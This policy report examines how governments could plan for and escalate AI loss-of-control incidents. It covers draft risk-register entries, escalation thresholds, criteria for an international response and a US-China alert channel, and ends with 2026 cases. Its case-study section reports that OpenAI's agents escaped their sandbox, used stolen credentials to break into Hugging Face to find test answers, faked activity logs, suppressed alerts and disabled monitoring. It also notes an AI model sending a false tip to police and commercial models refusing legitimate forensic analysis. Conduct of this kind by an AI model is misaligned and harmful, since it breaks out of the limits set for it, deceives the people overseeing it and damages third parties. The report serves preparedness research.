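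This proposal mainly covers the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes, and prevention usually achieves more for the same effort. But the proposal doesn't settle how officials would respond to an agent that had already escaped. Also, TC260's guidelines address companies that provide AI services, so they might not clearly cover a model that a developer is still testing privately.

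In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess events that could seriously set back human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for them and published it in October 2024. The assessment covered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and treated AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse.

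A 30-year assessment can help the government decide what research to fund, but it is less useful for planning an exercise next spring. The known escapes of 2026 were also far too small to count as catastrophes under the Act. Responders would probably benefit more from two other parts of the Act, which require a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy.

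The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy, published in March 2025, bases planning on the consequences of emergencies. Its 30 actions include holding regular EU-wide exercises and encouraging households to keep 72 hours of supplies. National governments already send the European Commission summaries of their risk assessments, and the strategy includes plans for a joint assessment of risks and threats across the EU.

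That assessment could connect two groups of officials who may otherwise have little contact. A developer would report a serious AI incident to the AI Office, while the Commission's civil protection staff would arrange help for a country that had lost its water supply. A shared scenario would give the two groups a reason to decide in advance when to contact each other.

### A draft entry for an AI control incident

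A British risk register entry could describe a scenario in which several hundred AI agents escape a sandbox during a test abroad while looking for more computing power. Over a bank holiday weekend, they use stolen passwords to get into a British data centre and free up space by deleting the files of customers, including hospitals, councils and payroll firms. The developer stops the original agents after six hours, but copies run on rented servers for another nine days. Hospitals cancel operations, and some customers need months to rebuild their records.

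The scores below are only illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Owner | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Period | Five years, since nobody intends the harm |
| Likelihood | 4 (5–25%), but plausibly anywhere from 2 to 5 |
| Human welfare | 3: about 50 deaths, mainly from delayed treatment |
| Essential services | 3: hospitals and councils lose systems for two weeks |
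| Economy | 3: about £700 million |
| Public behaviour, security and international relations | 2 each |
| Environment | 0 |
| Overall impact | 3, but plausibly from 2 to 5 |
| Confidence | Low |
| Capabilities needed | A developer contact at all hours; staff who can check for remaining copies; a way to isolate a data centre; paper procedures in hospitals |

The impact scores can be compared with those in the UK's National Risk Register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 register gives a cyberattack on data centres a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A hospital that loses its records suffers in much the same way whoever deleted them, so it seems reasonable to borrow its impact figures from the register.

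The comparison is weaker for how far the damage spreads. A flood stays in one river basin, but copies of an agent could enter several data centres at once, or switch from data centres to banks. If 20 centres failed together, hospitals could no longer borrow capacity from each other, and deaths might rise much more than twentyfold. Officials have almost no experience to help them judge how likely that is.

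Likelihood is even harder to score. A department can use decades of water levels to estimate the chance of a river flood, but it has little more than one summer of public cases for AI control incidents. Those cases make another escape within five years close to certain, but none of the publicly known escapes caused anything like the damage in the scenario. The score depends on what share of escapes would become this serious, which nobody knows.

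Suppose AI agents escape and reach another organisation in Britain ten times a year, or 50 times in five years, and each escape has the same independent chance of becoming the worst case.

| Share of escapes that become the worst case | Chance of at least one in five years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 5 |
| 1 in 300 | 15% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2 |

All four shares are defensible on present evidence. The figure of ten escapes a year is also a guess, because companies may not have disclosed every incident and the number could change quickly. Developers will probably run far more agents in 2029 than they do now, and those agents will be more capable, but developers may also have much better sandboxes.

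Another problem with the method is that officials have to decide whether the risk is malicious. An AI control incident has no attacker, so it should get the five-year period used for accidents. But malicious risks get two years because criminals' plans change quickly, and AI technology changes at least as fast. The choice can alter the score. If the annual chance were a steady 6%, the chance would be about 27% over five years, which scores 5, but about 12% over two years, which scores 4.

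Officials could partly copy the method for malicious risks. UK AISI can test whether a model can break into a network, and data centres can test their own defences, which would give evidence on capability and vulnerability. Intent is harder to assess, because an agent could delete hospital records to make room for its own files without meaning to harm the hospital.

Expert surveys are another way to fill the gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Taken literally, this would put many AI risks in the same part of the British chart as a pandemic, or higher. But the survey's examples of catastrophe are as different as a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, and its risks include gradual ones such as inequality. Such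 a survey can help check a department's score, but it can't replace a specific scenario.

This uncertainty would not make an AI entry unusual. Officials published the new digital resilience failure entry even though they put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25% and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.

### What listing did for pandemics

Britain's experience with Covid-19 is one reason to doubt that a risk register changes much. Pandemic influenza had been among the most serious risks in the British register since the first edition in 2008, yet more than 200,000 people in Britain died with Covid-19.

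The government had done a lot in response to the warning. It wrote a pandemic strategy in 2011, bought a stockpile of protective equipment and medicines, and ran a large flu exercise, Cygnus, in October 2016. The official report on Cygnus found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Most of its recommendations were still unfinished when Covid arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. The government had not updated the 2011 strategy either.

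The scenario was also too narrow. Until 2023 officials based the worst case on an illness like flu, assuming that a plan for flu would suit other airborne diseases. The 2017 register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but that scenario involved at most about 100 deaths. In 2024 the public inquiry into Covid concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Still, the preparations were of some use. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency law for a flu pandemic, and in March 2020 they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act. The stockpile helped in the first weeks, although it lacked some equipment that hospitals needed. Britain would probably not have done better in 2020 if the register had left pandemics out. The evidence suggests that listing a risk prompts some preparation, but that the preparation becomes outdated unless somebody checks it.

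Other critics object to planning for one listed event at a time. DIGIT reported that a 2021 House of Lords inquiry wanted the government to prepare more generally instead of trying to forecast separate risks. Five years later, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* still found that most plans dealt with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, although several might happen together or trigger one another. An AI control incident could easily involve several emergencies in either of these ways.

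Robert Hall, who has written a book on resilience, adds that the 2023 register came out months after the government strategies it should have shaped. This is a fair criticism of the public document, but the classified assessment existed earlier, so the people writing the strategies could have used it.

The pandemic record is a reason to plan for more than one AI scenario. If officials planned only for agents that delete files in a data centre, they might be as poorly prepared for an agent that makes payments or moves machinery as they were for a coronavirus. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method so that departments can consider several scenarios for the same risk, and it will begin making changes in 2027.

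### Why a rough entry would still be useful

Even if the scores in a draft entry were poorly estimated, officials would have to name a department as the risk's owner. The science department is the obvious choice, since it includes UK AISI and already has scenarios for loss of control. The Cabinet Office could then ask the department whom it would call, which developers had given it an emergency number, and when it had last tried those numbers. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers don't depend on whether the likelihood is scored 3 or 4.

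The owner would also have to list the capabilities it needs. In the draft above, hospitals already practise working on paper, but it's much less clear who would check that every copy of an agent had stopped. By making the list, officials could find out before an incident that no team is able to do this.

A score in the register can look better founded than it is, and a low one might persuade ministers that they can ignore AI. Giving the score a low confidence rating and a date for its next review would reduce this problem. The register also has 95 risks already, and departments can't give all of them proper attention, so they have to set priorities. The Lords committee wants one Cabinet minister to be responsible solely for resilience, with plans that officials test regularly, according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

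The entry could be short if the science department published more detail elsewhere, as UKHSA already does for health risks. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) describes those risks more fully than the national register has room for, so that hospitals and public health teams can plan from it. An AI version could describe several control incidents and the help that victims should expect, without showing an attacker how to cause one.

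## When an incident should be escalated

Officials prepared for an AI control incident still have to recognise one among the reports they receive, most of which will turn out to be minor. An escalation threshold is the condition that moves an incident to a higher level of decision-making, for example from CISA's analysts to the White House, or from one government to another. It has to take effect while senior officials can still do something useful. But if they get an alarm every week and nearly all are false, they will stop reading them carefully and may overlook a real one.

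### Four kinds of threshold

Officials could base a threshold on the harm an AI system has done, the capabilities it has shown, its operator's ability to stop it, or the failure of a safety claim its developer made in advance. These thresholds would trigger escalation at very different times.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's tests show in March that a new model can copy itself to another computer if it finds a password. The developer keeps its agents in a sandbox and states in its safety documents that they can't reach the internet from there. At 8 pm on a Friday in June, an agent gets onto the internet anyway and starts a copy of itself on a rented server. By 10 pm engineers have shut down the original and found that they can't stop the copy. On Sunday afternoon the copy breaks into a port's servers in search of more computing power, causing the port's cranes to stop working.

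| Threshold | When it goes off | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | March | Leaves months to prepare | Nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Weakened safety claim | Friday, 8 pm, if somebody notices | Needs no harm | Depends on what the developer chose to claim |
| Operator can't stop the system | Friday, 10 pm | Needs no forecast of what the system will do | The operator may wrongly think it has control |
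| Harm done | Sunday afternoon | Easy to explain and check | Often too late |

Most current rules, including nearly all of California's reporting triggers and the federal severity scale under PPD-41, rely on actual or likely harm. But the first person to notice a danger often can't see the harm it causes. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) gives the theft of a model's weights as an example. The developer may know that the weights were stolen but is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. If the rule requires confirmed harm, officials may hear about the theft only after the harm has become severe and permanent.

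A capability threshold helps officials decide how seriously to take later incident reports, but it is a poor trigger for escalation because a test result doesn't mean that an incident has happened. If officials already knew that a model could copy itself, even a vague report that an agent had gained internet access would deserve a phone call within minutes.

Loss of control is a simpler threshold to check. An official can ask the developer whether it can stop the system, and nobody has to predict what the system will do next. The answer may be wrong, since engineers may shut down every AI agent they know about and believe they have finished while others are still running. This threshold also misses misuse. If a criminal gets a chatbot's help with a nerve agent, its operator could switch it off at any time but doesn't know there is a reason to.

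Control can also be lost gradually. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control by the severity and duration of the outcome. They argue that vague definitions encourage false alarms and make early warning harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways left to contain the harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. If that's right, officials should set the threshold for escalation well below level 5, while corrective measures still have some effect.

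*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The distinction is useful for planning, because the impossible cases call for investing beforehand in systems that an AI would find hard to attack. It would be hard to use as a threshold for escalation, because nobody would know at the start which kind of incident had begun.

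Once an incident was under way, Ortega's proposed trigger, a weakened safety claim, would be met earliest. For an incident without precedent, loss of control and a weakened safety claim seem the best triggers, because officials can apply both without knowing what the agent is doing or why. A list of dangerous abilities includes only those that somebody thought to test. The International Health Regulations address a similar problem with new diseases by having governments ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A cluster of strange pneumonia cases can therefore require notification before anyone has identified the virus. A similar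 set of questions for AI incidents could include whether the developer can explain what its system did.

### How many alarms would be false

Early triggers usually produce more false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports of AI incidents a year, and 2 of them are grave. Its staff use a checklist that catches 90% of grave incidents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

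- Grave incidents flagged: 90% of 2, or 1.8
- Other incidents flagged: 5% of 998, or 49.9
- Total alarms: about 52, of which 3.5% are real

The agency would have about one alarm a week, with 28 false alarms for every real one. The checklist handles 95% of ordinary reports correctly, but there are 499 ordinary reports for every grave one, so the 5% it gets wrong far outnumber the real alarms.

Suppose an analyst makes a quick second check before escalating an alarm. The analyst phones the developer to ask what the agent has reached and whether engineers can stop it, and confirms at least one fact with someone else, such as the company that owns the server. A strict version might escalate 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, while a cautious version might escalate 99% of real alarms and 20% of false ones.

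| | Alarms a year | Real alarms | Share that are real | Grave incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 51.7 | 1.8 | 3.5% | One every 5 years |
| Checklist and strict check | 6.6 | 1.6 | 25% | One every 2.6 years |
| Checklist and cautious check | 11.8 | 1.8 | 15% | One every 4.6 years |

The strict check leaves the fewest alarms, but the agency would miss almost twice as many grave incidents. The cautious check looks better. With it, senior officials would get about one alarm a month, roughly one in seven would be real, and the agency would miss hardly any more grave incidents than with the checklist alone. If each check took an hour, analysts would spend about 52 hours a year on them.

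These calculations assume that the check and the checklist are wrong in different cases. If both depend on the developer's own account, a mistake in that account will mislead the agency at both steps. A checklist that used companies' severity scores would have this weakness.

The right threshold also depends on how common grave incidents are. If 20 of the 1,000 reports were grave, the checklist alone would produce about 67 alarms, 18 of them for grave incidents. Officials might then prefer to hear about every alarm directly.

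An agent can do more damage while the analyst is on the phone. To limit this, the agency could take minor precautions as soon as the checklist flags a report and save disruptive ones for reports that pass the check. A weakened safety claim might be enough for one duty officer to call another and ask the cloud provider to have an engineer ready. If the agent had reached someone else's network and the developer couldn't stop it, officials could form a coordination group. They might want evidence that serious harm had occurred or was imminent before asking a data centre to disconnect its customers.

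### RAND's study of emergency preparedness

A year before the escapes of summer 2026, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, covers cases in which people fail to restrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. It divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and looks for gaps in each.

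Experts disagree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would affect those abilities, and which warning signs are best for detecting it. Governments rely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and independent evaluators check little of this work. A model may also act differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anyone can alter an open model and run it where no one is monitoring it.

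Companies' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation, so one developer might notify the government of an event that another would leave to its on-duty staff.

Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. This is a good reason to escalate early, since an hour's delay matters much more when an agent has rented fifty servers than when it is running on one.

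Their recommendations include several that bear directly on thresholds:

- Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
- Developers should write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly.
- Governments should consider mandatory reporting, and should give developers' employees a safe way to raise concerns.
- Governments should improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources.
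- Developers should prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

Tracking computing resources could be especially useful in a case like the port's, where the urgent job is to find a copy on a server the developer doesn't own.

Governments have since acted on some of this advice by defining control incidents and requiring some reports. But the gap in escalation remains, because the American agencies that want companies to score their incidents do not appear to have said at what score senior officials would become involved.

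*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such an exercise helps officials practise what to do after an incident has been escalated. To test the threshold for escalation, an agency would need a different drill, in which junior staff have to find the one serious incident among fifty routine reports.

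### Triggers for an international response

In the port case, the developer might be in California, the rented server in Singapore and the port in the Netherlands. Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when an incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident in scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Does it meet an immediate trigger? These include help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control.
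4. Should officials judge it alone or with related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale with five levels?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. Was it a near-miss that exposed a risk other developers or countries have not dealt with adequately?

An incident that meets an immediate trigger is escalated to other governments at once, even if no one has confirmed harm yet. The port case would therefore qualify at 10 pm on Friday. A near-miss leads only to an alert.

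Gomez and her team tested the criteria on real incidents and compared them with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Besides the reliance on confirmed harm, they found two weaknesses that could make officials miss incidents. Rules that consider one event at a time can overlook harm that builds up over many, such as large-scale manipulation. Some legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly. For example, an engineer responding to an incident can't easily tell whether an agent has infringed an EU law that protects fundamental rights.

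They also found that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered those campaigns, so an international arrangement that relied only on developers would have missed them.

The order of the questions could cause trouble, because the port's staff might have no idea on Sunday afternoon that AI was involved, and finding out could take days. Officials should probably treat a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved as enough to pass the first question. Leaving out military systems makes agreement easier but also excludes the incidents most likely to start a conflict.

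The main practical difficulty, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, is that it is unclear who applies the criteria and decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. For diseases, the head of the WHO decides after hearing from a committee of experts. AI has no equivalent, so one government will have to contact another.

### The US-China incident channel

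American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) suggests a smaller mismatch, since it also lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator as participants. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

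Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Later that week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

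*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future U.S. proposal, so the governments may have agreed on little more than the principle.

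Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries and let them compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has also said each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

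### Whether anyone answers

Earlier hotlines have a mixed record.

| Link | Set up | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Moscow | 1963 | The two governments used it dozens of times |
| Washington and Beijing, for leaders | 1998 | Calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan |
| Defense Telephone Link, for the American and Chinese militaries | 2008 | China left it dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023 |

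The Moscow hotline carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour, so somebody was always at the other end. Both governments also badly wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, called the link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

The Chinese examples, most of which come from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, are less encouraging. The Belgrade case resembles an AI control incident. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, by mistake according to Washington, and Beijing did not respond when the United States tried to explain. If an American developer's agent wiped servers in Shanghai, a president who phoned to call it an accident might also get no response.

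China's leaders may have ignored the call because they wanted to show anger or avoid looking weak at home. Chinese officials have also worried that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

Sceptics can point to this record and to the weak incentives to send a warning. A government that admits it can't stop an agent also reveals what its companies can build and how badly they guard it, and the other side may suspect a trick. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides were "unlikely to solve any major problems" at their first meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

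Supporters argue for the US-China dialogue without claiming that the two governments trust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes the dialogue as resting on "mutual interest". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The shared interest is clearest when an accident looks like an attack. A speech published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. An essay in Lawfare describes a hypothetical case in which a military AI system does something its commanders never intended, and the American side wants to tell China immediately.

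The same essay describes a hypothetical AI system in a third country that starts accumulating money and probing critical infrastructure, leaving Washington and Beijing only minutes to act together. A channel limited to each side's own models might not cover that case. Openly published models are also difficult, because a Chinese developer may not know who is running its model or where.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the unanswered calls are a reason to build a separate channel for AI. The military line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the existing channels lack specialists who could judge what an AI incident means. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings in which officials would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.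 They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Their model is a set of military talks on safety at sea. However, China suspended those talks after Pelosi's visit and they resumed only in 2024, so politics can interrupt even a narrow technical channel.

The supporters have the better case if the channel is mainly for technical warnings. A written alert can help as long as an engineer reads it, whereas a leader's phone call fails if nobody picks up. If an American agent had copied itself to a Chinese cloud provider, the US government could send the server's address, the time of the break-in and a way to recognise the copy. Chinese engineers could then shut the copy down without their government replying or admitting that it had received help. Both countries would need to keep technical staff on duty at all hours and send frequent test messages. They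 could start with one narrow trigger, such as an agent that its developer can't stop and that has reached the other country.

Such a channel would still depend on how quickly developers report incidents to their own government. If a US developer took as long to report an agent in a Chinese network as OpenAI took to tell Australia, the US government would have nothing to send through the channel for a month.

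## How the channels performed in four cases from 2026

Companies and officials had four chances to use these channels in 2026. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, after telling the US government. The Hugging Face break-in has by far the fullest public record, so it best shows who told whom, and when.

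### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, and a research model it never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for the answers to the test. They did this using previously unknown software flaws and passwords that other people had left exposed online.

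Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training gets a task that it can't do without the internet. It tries to get online and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for each other on an internal server. One uses a stranger's Hugging Face credentials |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
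| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds that somebody has taken control of it, rebuilds it, and reports a flaw to JFrog, which makes the software |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
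| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in has affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alarm goes off at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials and realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

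The first signs may be even older, since OpenAI also lists a file that agents left on the internal server on 20 April.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The last time, they found an unauthorised administrator account on the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that agents were passing messages to each other. The monitoring partly worked, but staff mistook what they saw first for a noisy test and then for a damaged server. They handled the damaged server well, and told JFrog about the flaw within about a day, because security teams have a familiar procedure for software flaws. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of incident, and that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

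In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found another early sign. The agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that this was part of the July break-in. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July incident if it had caught the activity in May. That is possible, but staff who saw clearer signs in June let the test continue.

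Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It closed the gap, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its passwords. Its staff then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, but the commercial AI models they tried first refused to help because the material looked like an attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Other victims may face the same refusals and could lose that time if they don't have a suitable model ready.

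On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but dates OpenAI's first enquiry as a customer to 16 July.

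According to the later timeline, both companies deserve some of the credit for working out who was behind the attack. Some early critics had assumed that Hugging Face worked it out, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in a widely shared post quoted in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Neither company was trying to identify the attacker when they made the connection, and they might easily have taken longer. If Hugging Face could have sent the names of suspicious servers to other AI companies through a body like the planned AI-ISAC, an OpenAI engineer might have recognised one straight away.

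OpenAI then responded fairly quickly but incompletely. By 23 July it had reported that all work on that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. If OpenAI needed nine days to find every version on its own computers, officials should be careful about accepting a developer's early assurance that everything has stopped.

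### What the authorities knew

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July mentions a report to "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. The company had called the FBI before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's models were involved, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Hugging Face had reported a crime by an unknown attacker, but five days later its chief executive said the attacker had meant no harm. It was unclear at that point whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

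It's harder to establish whom OpenAI told. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gave no names or dates. The FBI declined to answer when Combs asked whether OpenAI had reported the incident, and the Office of the National Cyber Director hadn't replied by the time his article came out.

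The White House had been briefed within two days of the public announcement. On 23 July an official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, knew about the incident and was following it, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not say who had briefed Kratsios or when, so the briefing could have been a prompt warning from OpenAI or a summary of the company's blog post.

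There is no public confirmation that either company notified CISA or CAISI. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July doesn't mention either agency. The response section of its technical report names Hugging Face, JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike and the outside researchers who reviewed the models' behaviour, but no government body. OpenAI may have contacted both agencies privately. It had a testing agreement with CAISI, whose staff could have helped officials understand the models' capabilities. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, as GovAI noted, though it is unclear when.

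Members of Congress who oversee CISA seem to have had only public information. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. Their letter cites only OpenAI's announcement and press reports (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Four days later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described a "network of connections" between government and industry that would adapt to a breach and try to fix it quickly. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he said a flexible structure for sharing information "needs to be built". That fits the public record from July, when each company seems to have chosen its own contacts.

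California did have a standing channel: its Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told legislators that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a POLITICO report cited by the trade newsletter Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That could mean anything from an early call with OpenAI to following the news.

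Snow's conclusion may not be final, because the law's trigger for deceptive models might still apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions in July:

- **Deception.** The agents got around their restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test meant to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and had not designed the test to make agents deceive it or attack a real company.
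- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet, because the incident caused no injuries and limited financial damage.

A month later, the first condition looked easier to meet. Mission Local reported that METR, the research organisation that reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, had found that agents faked parts of their activity logs. Whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk is still debatable. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file a report containing little more than a date and a short description. It had already published more than that on 21 July.

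The METR and Redwood review can't establish when OpenAI should have told people. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or remedied it. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports that the period began on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when the agents first got onto the internet, and the week after 13 July, when OpenAI discovered it was responsible and had to decide whom to call.

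### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now has AI systems that read its agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and is extending them to all work where a model can use tools. These systems are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

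According to OpenAI, this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alarm reached staff on 27 June, and they decided to carry on. The rule about pausing is therefore probably the more important change, since staff can no longer continue just because they aren't sure.

The alarms also have to keep working. In early October OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the five and a half hours between the alarm on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

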